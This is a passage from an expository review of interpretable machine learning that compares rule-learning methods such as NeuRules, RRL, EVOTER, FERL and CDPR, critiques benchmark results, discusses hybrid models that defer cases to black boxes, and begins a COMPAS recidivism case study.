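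After training, the program fixes the cut-offs, keeps every condition with a weight above zero and sorts the rules by priority. Xu and colleagues prove that the soft conditions approach the hard ones as the temperature falls to zero, but training stops before the temperature reaches zero, so the soft and hard models can still disagree. Suppose "over 60, predict stroke" has priority 3 and "non-smoker, predict no stroke" has priority 2. For a non-smoker aged 61, the age condition has a value of only 0.56 at the final temperature. Multiplying this by the rule's priority gives about 1.7, against 2 for the other rule, so the soft list gives the non-smoker rule about 96 per cent of the weight and predicts no stroke. The hard list predicts a stroke because the age rule applies and has the higher priority. A condition with a very small weight, such as 0.0001, can also make the models disagree, because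 it barely affects the soft rule but becomes a full condition in the hard one.

Xu and colleagues tested NeuRules on 22 two-class datasets, with a limit of ten rules and five rounds of cross-validation. They compared it with eight other rule learners, four of which appear below. RL-Net also trains a rule list by gradient descent but fixes the order of the rules in advance. CLASSY greedily chooses rules that give a short description of the data.

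| Method | Mean accuracy | Median conditions per rule | Mean conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | 0.80 | 4 | 7.9 |
| RL-Net | 0.79 | 6 | 9.7 |
| CLASSY | 0.78 | 3 | 2.9 |
| RIPPER | 0.75 | 2 | 1.9 |
| CORELS (datasets it finished) | 0.68 | 2 | 1.8 |

The models differ in size despite the limit of ten rules, because a NeuRules rule has on average four times as many conditions as a RIPPER rule. Some of the older methods' low scores also look like the result of mistakes in running them. On the Juvenile dataset, 13 per cent of the examples are positive and RIPPER's accuracy was 0.13, the same as predicting the rarer class for every example. Without that dataset, RIPPER's average rises to 0.78 and NeuRules leads by about two points instead of five or six. CORELS scored 0.20 on data where 80 per cent of the examples belong to one class. An exact search that minimises training errors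 plus a penalty for length should never do that, because an empty list that predicts the more common class would score better.

NeuRules has a clearer advantage on numeric data. On Ring, which has 20 numeric columns, its accuracy was 0.92 and the next best was 0.83. The older methods had only five cut-offs per column there. NeuRules was two or three points behind RL-Net on Android Malware and Phishing, which have only yes/no features.

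Xu and colleagues also removed parts of NeuRules and measured the change in its average F1 score, weighted by class size. Without the slack, the average fell by about a third of the 0-to-1 scale, and with a fixed rule order it fell by 0.05. In the text, they report a loss of 0.03 to 0.04 from choosing cut-offs in advance, but their detailed results show losses of 0.05 to 0.14. On six datasets with more than two classes, NeuRules averaged 0.83, RL-Net 0.75 and CLASSY 0.74. The averages printed in the paper are higher, and match the scores only if the hardest dataset is left out.

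The experiments include no black-box model, so they compare NeuRules only with other rule learners. The user must also choose the number of rules before training.

### RRL: correcting the discrete model with a soft model's gradient

The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which Zhuo Wang and colleagues published in 2021, keeps a soft and a discrete version of the model throughout training. Its first layer turns numbers into yes/no tests, and the next layers combine the tests with AND and OR. A final layer adds up the weights of the rules that apply. Every possible connection has a strength between 0 and 1 in the soft version, and the discrete version includes only the connections with strengths above 0.5.

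Wang and colleagues call their training method gradient grafting:

1. Run the discrete model and calculate how its error would change if its output changed slightly.
2. Run the soft model and calculate how its output would change if each strength changed slightly.
3. Multiply the two results, and adjust each strength in the direction that should reduce the error.

The change in a strength *θ* is −η × (∂*L*/∂*Ȳ*) × (∂*Y*/∂*θ*), where *L* is the error, *Ȳ* the discrete output, *Y* the soft output and η the step size.

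For example, suppose an OR should include the rule "over 60 and a smoker", but its connection to that rule has a strength of only 0.4. The discrete model therefore leaves the rule out and fails to predict a patient's stroke. The discrete model's error would fall if its output rose, and a stronger connection raises the soft model's output, so training increases the strength. After several such steps, the strength passes 0.5 and the discrete model includes the rule.

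Unlike NeuRules, RRL measures its errors on the discrete model from the start, so no final conversion can lower its accuracy. But it chooses the direction of each training step using the soft model, so a step may not improve the discrete one. The result is also harder to read than a rule list, because several rules can contribute to one prediction and the reader has to add up their weights, as with Hoadley's credit score.

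Wang and colleagues tested RRL on nine small and four large datasets and reported that it outperformed other interpretable methods. It did less well in later experiments by Xu and colleagues, where its mean accuracy was 0.76, four points below NeuRules. Tsetlin machines and logic-gate networks also learn logical rules by many small adjustments, and researchers have demonstrated them mainly on images and text.

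### EVOTER: rule sets that reproduce and mutate

Evolution only needs a score for each complete rule set, so it can train rules even though they have no gradient. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) starts with a population of rule sets, scores each one on the task, and uses the better ones as parents. A child may combine the first rules of one parent with the last rules of the other, combine random rules from both, or merge the conditions of two rules that lead to the same action. Random mutations then change a cut-off, add or remove a condition, or reorder the rules. The program rejects mutations that make a rule contradict itself, and it produces children only from rules that have applied to at least one example.

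A condition in EVOTER can compare a feature with a number or with another feature, multiply features by coefficients, raise them to powers, or use a value from several minutes earlier. A single condition can therefore describe a sloping boundary, which an ordinary small tree cannot approximate closely.

Shahrzad and colleagues compared EVOTER with other methods on four classification tasks, training on 70 per cent of the data and testing on the rest. The table gives accuracies and the reported number of conditions or tests.

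| Task | EVOTER | Decision tree | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.99 (5 conditions) | 1.00 (50 tests) | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 0.98 (5) | 0.98 (127) | 0.99 |
| Human activity, prepared features | 0.96 (35) | 0.96 (262,143) | 0.97 |
| Human activity, raw time series | 0.93 (61) | 0.92 (2,097,151) | 0.94 |

Accuracy of 0.96 on six kinds of activity with 35 conditions would be impressive, but the reported tree sizes cannot be right. The activity data has about 7,200 training examples, so a tree with one example in every leaf has about 7,200 tests. The reported sizes are exactly 2¹⁸ − 1 and 2²¹ − 1, which are the sizes of trees with every possible branch filled in. This suggests that Shahrzad and colleagues calculated them from the depth. The claim that EVOTER's models are orders of magnitude smaller depends partly on these figures. EVOTER's own figures for the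 raw time series are also inconsistent. Its rule sets used 142 features on average, but 61 conditions can include at most 122.

Shahrzad and colleagues used EVOTER to evolve rules that recommend treatments in two medical tasks, and compared them with small neural networks that they also evolved. For heart failure, the predicted death rate was 10.8 per cent with the rules and 10.7 per cent with the networks. Removing rules that never applied cut one example rule set from 46 rules to 28, plus a default. For diabetes, the networks did slightly but significantly better. In both tasks, a black-box model scored each treatment by predicting the patient's outcome, so the rules were not learned from labels alone. Rules can also score well because of errors in that model, and nobody tested the treatments on patients.

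The diabetes rules show how the richer conditions make rules harder to read. One rule prescribes the drug glyburide if "age 60 to 70" is at least 1.2 times "age 10 to 20". If each age group is recorded as 1 or 0, this is true for everyone except patients aged 10 to 20. A domain expert translated the condition into plain English as any age except 60 to 70, which would be wrong for both age groups.

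### FERL as a common yardstick on 30 datasets

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested many of these methods on the same 30 tabular datasets in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*. Their method, Fast Evidential Rule Learning (FERL), also uses soft conditions, but grows a tree greedily instead of training it by gradient descent.

The larger versions of FERL draw many random samples of the data and find the best cut-off in each. They use the median of these cut-offs for the split, and the spread determines how soft the split is. If the median is 60 and the split is soft for two years on either side, a patient aged 61 goes 75 per cent into the "over 60" branch and 25 per cent into the other.

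Each leaf that a patient reaches supplies evidence for the classes, and the rest of its weight counts as "don't know". FERL combines the leaves using a rule from the theory of evidence. If 80 per cent of the patients in the "over 60" leaf had a stroke, and 20 per cent of those in the other leaf did, the patient aged 61 gets 0.564 for stroke, 0.221 for no stroke and 0.215 for "don't know". FERL predicts a stroke, but it can return several classes if the "don't know" share is large enough. A person could repeat the calculation by hand, though it takes more work than following one path through an ordinary tree.

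All methods learned from about three fifths of each dataset. The sizes below are average numbers of leaves or rules.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| FERL, compact | 77.8 | 6 |
| RL-Net | 74.8 | 195 |
| RRL | 77.9 | 201 |
| C4.5 | 78.2 | 254 |
| FERL, medium | 79.2 | 43 |
| NeuRules | 79.3 | 19 |
| CART | 79.8 | 175 |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 80.6 | 28 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1 | – |
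| FERL, deep | 83.2 | 143 |
| Evidential deep learning (a neural network) | 84.7 | – |
| Gradient boosting | 85.6 | – |
| Random forest | 86.6 | – |

The compact FERL trees averaged fewer than six rules and came within half a point of C4.5's trees, which were more than forty times larger. This agrees with van der Linden and colleagues' finding that greedy trees are often much larger than they need to be. But C4.5 is a weak standard, so coming close to it does not show that six rules are enough. The compact trees misclassified 22.2 per cent of examples, about two thirds more than the random forest's 13.4 per cent.

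Deep FERL closed more than half of that gap, but its tree had 143 leaves and paths of up to 12 tests. A tree that size would not fit on Rudin's index card, and one prediction can draw on several leaves. Deep FERL's advantage over logistic regression was not statistically significant. About half of the average difference came from one dataset, Banana, where the two classes form interlocking crescents that a straight boundary cannot separate.

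Gradient descent did not give rules a clear advantage in accuracy either. NeuRules was half a point less accurate than CART, although its lists had only about one rule for every nine leaves in CART's trees. RRL and RL-Net were both larger and less accurate than CART. FERL ranked first, but Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez had a reason to tune it carefully and no obvious reason to prefer one of its rivals to another, so their ranking of the rivals is more informative.

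### CDPR: few rules that cover most examples

A short rule set can be accurate even if its rules seldom apply, because a default prediction is used for everyone else. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) aimed to give most people an explicit reason for their prediction. Their method, CDPR, takes candidate rules from a boosted ensemble of trees and keeps those that are accurate and short. It then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most examples and discards candidates that overlap too much with it. This procedure has a mathematical guarantee on how many examples the rules cover, but not on how accurate they are.

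On 12 datasets, the better version of CDPR had a mean accuracy of 0.85 with about seven rules of at most four conditions each, and the rules covered 97 per cent of the test examples. RIPPER's accuracy was 0.80 and its rules covered 31 per cent. RIPPER's coverage is lower partly because it does not normally learn rules for the most common class. If most patients are healthy, for example, it predicts that a patient is healthy because no rule for illness applied.

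The random forest's mean accuracy was also 0.85, but Antony and colleagues limited its trees to a depth of between three and seven, whereas Breiman's forests used fully grown trees. This restriction weakened the forest, so the near-tie is less support for small rule sets than a near-tie with a forest of fully grown trees would be.

### Why new methods win their authors' comparisons

Three of these papers used Magic, a dataset of 19,020 simulated telescope observations, so it is possible to compare their results directly.

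| Method on Magic | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 66 | Antony and colleagues |
| RIPPER | 78 | Xu and colleagues |
| CDPR | 82 | Antony and colleagues |
| NeuRules | 82 | Xu and colleagues |
| Random forest, limited depth | 84 | Antony and colleagues |
| FERL, deep | 86 | Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez |

Always predicting the more common class would be right 65 per cent of the time, so RIPPER learned almost nothing in one paper but a good deal in another. The data is unlikely to explain the difference, because logistic regression scored 79 per cent in the experiments of both Antony and colleagues and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez. The two RIPPER results came from different programs with different settings. CDPR beats the weaker RIPPER result by 16 points and would beat the stronger one by four. The limited forest also did worse than a single deep FERL tree, although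 forests were more accurate than FERL on average.

Comparisons can favour a new method even when nobody cheats. Authors who see their own method score 66 per cent look for the fault and fix it, but they have less reason to investigate when a rival does badly. They also choose the datasets, the size limit and how size is measured, often after months of working on problems that suit their method. A method that still loses may never be published. Comparisons by researchers with no new method to promote avoid some of these problems.

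Agreement between researchers who favour different methods is also useful evidence. Xu and colleagues and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez both found NeuRules more accurate than RL-Net and RRL. However, RL-Net was three points ahead of RRL in the first paper and three points behind it in the second.

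## Comparisons across many datasets and with black-box models

Most of the comparisons so far came from researchers promoting their own methods. Mattia Billa and three co-authors had no method to promote in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares sixteen existing methods on 216 datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. Nine of the methods are for regression (predicting numbers) and seven are for classification.

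### Seven readable classifiers on 79 datasets

Of the 216 datasets, 79 are two-class problems. The seven classifiers were greedy decision trees, GOSDT's optimal trees, logistic regression, naive Bayes (which combines evidence from the features as if they were independent), nearest neighbours (a vote among the most similar training examples) and two kinds of additive model. None was a random forest, boosted ensemble or large neural network, so the study ranks white-box models only against one another and cannot show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing one over a black-box model. The experiments therefore do not support Billa and colleagues' conclusion that modern interpretable methods can be "competitive".

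Each classifier was trained on half of a dataset, its settings were chosen on a quarter from up to 50 trials, and it was tested on the last quarter, with the parts rotated four times. Trees could have at most six levels. The score was F1 for the positive class.

Greedy trees scored slightly higher than GOSDT's, although GOSDT's were much smaller. Van der Linden and colleagues instead measured a small advantage for optimal trees, and the settings may explain the difference. GOSDT's penalty per leaf was never below 0.01, or 1 per cent of the training examples. If only 3 per cent of the examples are positive, a leaf that predicts the positive class must correctly identify at least a third of all positives, after subtracting its false alarms, to offset that penalty. A tree that always predicts the negative class is 97 per cent accurate but has an F1 score of 0. GOSDT's results did depend noticeably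 on class balance.

GOSDT also took about a hundred times as long to train as the greedy trees, even though Billa and colleagues used a faster version that takes its cut-offs from a boosted ensemble. They call the extra training time an interpretability tax. It hardly matters for a model that someone trains once a year and then uses to make decisions about people.

The classifiers had no stable overall ranking. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), one of the additive models, had a slight lead, naive Bayes was clearly worst, and the scores of the other five overlapped. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which method would score best. They described each dataset by eight measures, such as its size, its class balance and how often an example's nearest neighbour has a different label. They used a random forest to predict the difference in score between two methods from these measures.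 This worked for most pairs of regression methods, but for classifiers the predictions were rarely better than always assuming the average difference.

Although the methods' scores overlap across the 79 datasets, the gap between the best and worst classifier on a given dataset could be large. A user who wants a readable model should therefore try several kinds, since someone who tries only trees may conclude too early that readable models are inaccurate.

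### Additive models against black boxes

A 2025 study by Sven Kruschel and colleagues concentrated on additive models but also included black boxes. Billa and colleagues describe its results as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though on a narrower set of data. They chose the two additive models for their own study, EBM and a small neural network called IGANN, because Kruschel's study had found them among the best compromises between performance and interpretability.

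Like Hoadley's credit score, these results support Rudin's general claim more than the claim about rules. In these additive models, each feature's contribution is a curve. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see where the risk starts to climb, but to work out one patient's prediction from 30 features, she has to read 30 curves and add the results. Unlike a rule set, the model offers no short condition, such as "over 60 and a smoker", that is enough to determine the prediction. Researchers also disagree about how to score this kind of readability. Decision trees scored low on interpretability by Kruschel's criteria, a result that Billa and colleagues find counter-intuitive.

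The two kinds of model also suit different problems. In the eight-row table, the label is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. Suppose an additive model gives A the value *a*₀ or *a*₁ and B the value *b*₀ or *b*₁, and predicts 1 when the total is above some threshold. To match the label, *a*₀ + *b*₁ and *a*₁ + *b*₀ must both be above the threshold, and *a*₀ + *b*₀ and *a*₁ + *b*₁ must not be. This is impossible because both pairs of totals have the same sum, *a*₀ + *a*₁ + *b*₀ + *b*₁. A tree can represent the label but needs four leaves. EBM can represent it by adding a joint term for A and B, and Billa and colleagues allowed up to two such pairwise terms.

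Suppose a patient is at risk if at least five of nine risk factors are present. An additive model can represent this rule with nine equal weights and a threshold. A branch of a tree can end only once five factors are known to be present or five absent, so the tree needs 252 leaves. A tie between an EBM and a random forest therefore does not imply that a small tree would also tie.

### What "about as accurate" can hide

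Claims that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones are older than the current methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, claims that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

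A decision tree can have 90 per cent of a random forest's predictive power and still make far more mistakes, if predictive power means the improvement over always guessing the most common class. On Breiman's diabetes data, guessing this way is wrong for about 35 per cent of patients, the CART tree for 25.3 per cent and the forest for 24.2 per cent. The tree has 90 per cent of the forest's power, and the remaining difference would matter to few people. On his data about 26 letters, guessing is wrong about 96 per cent of the time, the tree 12.4 per cent and the forest 3.4 per cent. The tree again has 90 per cent of the forest's power, but it makes more than three and a half times as many mistakes.

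### The black-box standard in 2025 and 2026

Black-box models have also improved since Breiman's time. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that its maintainers update as new models appear and people find faults in it. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, all small or medium-sized. They ran 16 models on these about 25 million times in total, using around 15 years of computing time. Gradient boosting, the long-standing favourite for tabular data, no longer had a clear lead. Two newer neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, performed as well or better, as did foundation models on small datasets.

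TabPFN and TabICL, the pre-trained networks mentioned earlier, are foundation models for tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* reports that TabPFN learned from millions of artificial datasets and makes all its predictions for a new table in one pass. The 2022 version could handle 1,000 examples, and its 2025 successor could handle 10,000. TabPFN-2.5, from later that year, handles 50,000 and performs as well as complex ensembles tuned for four hours. TabICL accepts up to 500,000 examples.

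*Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, notes that the TabArena benchmark ranks models by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one that a model wins on a given dataset. A model can build such a lead by winning often but narrowly, so the rating does not measure how many more mistakes the losing model makes. *Position* also reports that models in TabArena reach their full strength only when several differently tuned copies of each are combined, so the strongest black boxes are ensembles of models that were already unreadable.

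Many papers on rule learning still compare their methods with a random forest or XGBoost, sometimes run with default settings. Both are good but older methods, so matching one of them in 2026 does not show that a rule learner predicts as well as the best current models. For a bank with 50,000 past loans, the relevant comparison is between rules and the model that currently predicts best.

### Small trees and black boxes on the same data

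On Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's 30 datasets, the gap between NeuRules and gradient boosting was about six percentage points. Experiments by Schwartz and colleagues show how much the gap between interpretable and black-box models varies across datasets. They studied trees that can pass a case to a black box, but on some datasets one of their trees classified every test case itself. The table compares the accuracy of the best such tree with that of the black box and that of always predicting the more common class.

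| Dataset | Commonest class (%) | Tree (%) | Black box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software defects | 93.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Thyroid disease | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| German credit | 70.0 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | 52.2 | 69.6 | 73.0 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 65.3 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| Sonar | 53.4 | 65.1 | 82.5 |
| MONK 1 (artificial) | 50.0 | 100.0 | 89.5 |

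The near-ties in the top rows are no evidence for readable models, because on the software and thyroid data the trees exactly match the baseline and the forest either matches it or does worse. These rows would still raise a tree's average in a comparison over many datasets.

The credit datasets fit Rudin's view that complex models gain little on noisy problems. The loss on FICO is 3.4 points, and part of it may come from how the data were prepared. Schwartz and colleagues split every numeric column once, at its median, before growing the trees, while the black box on that dataset used the full values.

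In the tic-tac-toe dataset, each example is a finished board, labelled by whether X has won. Eight easily checked rules, one for each line of three squares, classify every board correctly. The tree still scored nine points lower than the forest, because a tree has to test the lines one after another and repeat its tests on many branches. Since a readable model with no errors exists, the gap is due to a limitation of this kind of tree, not of readable models.

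On the mushroom data, the "black box" was a decision tree that a search had selected from several kinds of model. The MONK problem had only 124 examples, with labels generated by an exact logical rule. The exact search found a perfect tree and the forest did not. With 38 test cases, this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with van der Linden and colleagues' result for labels generated by a small tree. The sonar test set is also small, with 63 cases, but 17 points is still a large difference.

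### Rules taken from an ensemble

If a greedy tree chooses poor rules, a large ensemble might offer better ones. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, train a boosted ensemble and then select a few of its rules. They study regression tasks, so they measure performance by *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

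Their opening example predicts household income from an American survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A tree with four leaves had an *R*² of 0.28 on new data. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, had an *R*² of 0.55, but writing it out would take 32,000 rules. Ten rules extracted from the ensemble reached 0.50, which closes about four fifths of the gap between the tree and the ensemble.

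The method treats every node in every tree as a possible rule, made up of the tests on the way down to that node. It then looks for a set of nodes and a weight for each one that minimise

½ × (sum of squared errors) + (1/2γ) × (sum of squared weights)

with at most *K* rules. The second term discourages extreme weights. If the program selects a node, it may not also select any node below it in the same tree. Stopping at an upper node gives a shorter rule, so the program can take a rule with two conditions from one tree and a rule with five from another. Earlier extraction methods kept every rule at its full length. A user can also charge for conditions instead of rules, which favours short ones. On a second dataset, about wind, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

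Liu and colleagues report that their extracted rules consistently predicted better than those of earlier extraction methods and better than readable tree-based models learned directly from the data. However, the income example overstates the benefit of extraction because the extracted model is larger and more flexible than the tree. The tree has four leaves and can give only four different predictions, while the ten weighted rules can apply in up to 1,024 combinations, each with its own total. Like RRL's weighted rules, the extracted model is also harder to follow.

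The result bears on whether labels are enough without a black box as teacher. The ensemble supplies tens of thousands of candidate rules, but the final model is fitted to the true outcomes, as it is when a boosted ensemble supplies cut-offs to GOSDT. This suggests that direct learners fail partly because they search too few candidates, or search them in the wrong order. If so, a better direct search could do without the ensemble. But nobody has shown this for the income data, where 15,000 variables are far too many for an exact search for trees.

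Results from regression may also not hold for classification. With a numeric outcome, a rule gets credit for improving a prediction slightly, whereas a yes/no prediction changes only when the total crosses a threshold. In *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning*, a dissertation from Duke University, where Rudin works, Zhang (2026) makes the stronger claim that small models can match or exceed black boxes on regression, survival times and problems with several outcomes at once, if an exact search finds them. This claim, too, comes from someone who developed the methods.

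### Answering some cases by rule and deferring the rest

A single average does not show that some cases are easier than others. A hybrid model uses simple rules for the cases they handle well and passes the rest to a black box. It also uses readable rules to choose which cases to pass on, so anyone can check which kind of answer they got and why. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) defines the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that the readable part answers.

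They also give a reason why a hybrid might predict better than the black box alone. Its simple region leaves less room for overfitting. Suppose a square map is divided into 36 small squares and a model colours each one black or white, so there are 2³⁶ possible models. If we know in advance that the middle 16 squares form four uniform blocks, a model has to colour only 20 small squares and four blocks, and the number of possible models falls to 2²⁴. With 1,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound given earlier for finite sets of models then limits the gap between training and true error to 10.1 points instead of 12.0.

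Ferry and colleagues prove a more elaborate bound of this kind, which is tightest at some intermediate level of transparency. The proof assumes that a perfect hybrid exists, and the tightest version also assumes that one knows which region suits the simple model. They warn that the bound is loose and that the best level of transparency has to be found by experiment.

HybridCORELS, a program by Ferry and colleagues, extends the exact search for rule lists in CORELS and lets the user set a minimum transparency. The rules and the black box can be trained in either order. If the black box comes first, the search looks for rules that cover cases without losing much of the black box's accuracy. If the rules come first, the black box is trained with extra weight on the cases they don't cover, so that it specialises in them. Ferry and colleagues report that the hybrids performed as well as a black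 box alone, and sometimes better, while remaining partly transparent.

### The price of deferring

Schwartz and colleagues apply the idea to decision trees. Each leaf predicts a class or defers, and the tree should minimise

objective = share of examples misclassified + λ × share deferred + γ × number of leaves

The first term is the number of mistakes made by the whole system, including the black box. The penalty λ is the gain in accuracy a user requires in return for giving up an explanation. Suppose a leaf contains 100 patients, of whom the majority class is wrong for 20 and the black box is wrong for 8. At λ = 0.1, deferring to the black box adds 8 + 10 = 18 to the objective, compared with 20 for predicting the majority class, so the leaf defers. At λ = 0.15, deferring adds 23, so the tree predicts the majority class. The switch happens at λ = 0.12, the difference between the two error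 rates.

A user might prefer to set a limit, such as deferring no more than a third of the cases. Choosing which leaves to defer is then a knapsack problem, in which deferring a leaf uses part of the limit and avoids some errors. The two approaches can disagree. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' examples, a single split of seven rows gives four choices.

| Choice | Rows deferred | Errors | Cost at price λ per row |
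|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defer the left leaf | 3 | 2 | 2 + 3λ |
| Defer the right leaf | 4 | 1 | 1 + 4λ |
| Defer everything | 7 | 0 | 7λ |

If at most three rows may go to the black box, deferring the left leaf is best. No value of the deferral penalty λ leads to that choice, because it beats answering everything only if λ is below one third and beats deferring the right leaf only if λ is above 1. On 13 real datasets, the exact solution gained less than 0.3 percentage points on average over the penalty rule, so the simpler penalty rule is good enough in practice.

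Schwartz and colleagues built their trees in three ways. The first is an exact search that includes the option to defer to the black box. The second, PI-CART, chooses splits greedily, taking the black box's mistakes into account. The third grows an ordinary CART tree without considering the black box, then decides which leaves should defer. They intended the third as a simple baseline, but on 15 real datasets the average scores of all the methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

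### A limit on what a better tree can gain

They offer a theorem to explain the near-tie. Let *R* be the error rate of the CART tree when it classifies every case itself, and *R*\* the error rate of the best tree that never defers. Suppose the black box has the same error rate everywhere, and let *z*, the full penalty for deferring one case, be that rate plus λ.

1. The converted tree costs no more than the smaller of *R* and *z*, because it could answer everything or defer everything.
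2. In any leaf, the majority class is right at least half the time, so there are at least two cases for every error. Removing one error by deferring therefore costs at least 2*z*.
3. It follows that no deferring tree can cost less than *R*\* × min(1, 2*z*).
4. The difference between the two costs is largest when *z* equals *R*, where it is *R*(1 − 2*R*\*).

At any limit on deferral, the converted tree's error therefore exceeds the best achievable error by at most

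*R*(1 − 2*R*\*) + δ + α

Here "best achievable" means achievable by a tree that some value of λ could select, or by a mixture of such trees. The term δ allows for an imperfect choice of leaves, and α measures how unevenly the black box's mistakes are spread over the data. If CART has found the best tree and both extra terms are zero, the limit peaks at 12.5 points, when the tree's error rate is 25 per cent.

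The theorem gives only a loose bound. Even a perfect system could beat the converted tree by no more than the tree's error rate, *R*. For a tree with an error rate of 5 per cent, the theorem lowers this limit from 5 points to 4.5. At 25 per cent, it still permits a difference of 12.5 points, about twenty times what the experiments found. The theorem shows that conversion cannot fail badly when the black box is equally good everywhere, but something about the datasets must explain why the methods performed so similarly.

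The unevenness term does identify when the simple method fails. Schwartz and colleagues generated data in which one yes/no feature was unrelated to the label but showed where the black box was reliable. The black box was always right where the feature was 1 and guessed at random where it was 0. Splitting on such a feature does not help CART predict the label. The exact search and PI-CART both used the feature to defer only where deferring helped, and they clearly outperformed the converted trees. The exact search also did much better on two of the three MONK problems, where greedy splitting fails whether or not a tree can defer.

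### How many cases need the black box

To match the black box's accuracy, a tree must defer some cases, and the share it defers measures the remaining gap between the two. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system for converted CART trees and the share of test cases that the tree classified without deferring.

| Dataset | Black box alone (%) | Tree answers about half | Tree answers most |
|---|---|---|---|
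| Congressional votes | 96.2 | 96.2 (58% answered) | 96.2 (86%) |
| Breast tumours | 95.9 | 96.5 (49%) | 95.9 (88%) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5 | 95.5 (52%) | 95.1 (84%) |
| Diabetes | 76.0 | 76.6 (55%) | 74.7 (89%) |
| Radar returns | 94.4 | 91.5 (55%) | 88.7 (94%) |
| Heart disease | 81.5 | 75.9 (48%) | 72.2 (85%) |
| Spam | 94.7 | 90.9 (54%) | 83.0 (80%) |

For votes and breast tumours, a tree can classify more than four fifths of the cases without losing accuracy. On tic-tac-toe, the tree that classified every board was nine points less accurate than the forest, but deferring one board in six to the forest reduces the loss to 1.4 points, so most of the difficulty was in a small part of the data. On spam, however, the system's error rate is 9.1 per cent, compared with 5.3 for the forest alone, even when the tree defers almost half of the emails.

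These shares depend on how people prepared the data and how large a tree they allowed. In the experiment above, the spam tree used only whether each word count was above its median. Schwartz and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the trees could use the full numeric values and cross-validation chose their settings. Accuracy on spam, averaged over different levels of deferral, was then about 94 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent in the first experiment. Much of the apparent gap came from the crude cut-offs or the limit on size. The better trees may also have been larger, in which case some of the gain came from using trees that are harder to read.

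The second experiment compared trees with the 2024 rule lists of Nave Frost, Zachary Lipton, Yishay Mansour and Michal Moshkovitz, which apply rules in order and defer any case that no rule covers. Frost and colleagues had compared their lists with trees at only one point, using the largest model of each kind whose validation error was within half a percentage point of the black box's. The lists did better, but the two methods answered different shares of the cases, so one could be ahead on accuracy and the other on coverage. Schwartz and colleagues repeated the comparison on 13 datasets, with both methods answering the same share of cases. On the four largest datasets, which had between 10,459 and 41,188 examples, the difference was never more than 0.4 points. Trees were ahead by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average, but this lead came from small datasets where chance plays a large part. Schwartz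 and colleagues had their own method to promote, although they tuned the rule lists separately for every split of the data.

### Several deferring trees in a row

A person whose case goes to the black box still gets no readable reason. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) tries to shrink this group by sending deferred cases to a second tree, which may answer or defer to a third, and so on. Only cases that every tree defers reach the black box. If each of three trees deferred 40 per cent of the cases it received, 6.4 per cent of all cases would reach the black box.

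Each tree minimises an objective with one penalty for splits and another for deferrals. An exact search guarantees that replacing any deferral with a readable prediction would raise the objective, because the extra splits would add a larger penalty than removing the deferral would take away.

A second tree can still help because it receives the cases from all the deferring leaves together, whereas the first tree would need a separate split, with its own penalty, in each leaf. Suppose ten leaves defer, and testing a patient's blood pressure would lower the objective by 0.5 per cent in each, before the penalty for the split. If that penalty is 1 per cent, the split is not worth adding to any single leaf. One split at the top of a second tree incurs the same 1 per cent penalty but lowers the objective by 5 per cent in total.

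This makes explanations longer. The third tree predicts only the cases that the first two deferred, so a full explanation of its prediction includes a path through all three, just as a late rule in a rule list depends on every rule before it. The paper proves that the sequence of trees can be written as a fairly compact rule list.

If a tree defers 30 per cent of loan applicants, the certificate shows only that no readable rule for them would have improved the tree's overall score under the chosen penalties. A smaller penalty per split, or a new column in the data, might give some of them a rule.

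## Case studies in criminal justice, medicine and credit

The cases below show what people do with readable models, something that averages over many datasets leave out. People read these models closely and argued about them, and hospitals adopted one.

### New charges in Florida

Broward County in Florida used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica published the county's records and argued that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the records of 6,907 defendants to find out whether the secret formula predicted any better than a short rule list. CORELS, their exact search program, learned this one:

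- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
- Else if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
- Else if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
- Else predict no new charge.

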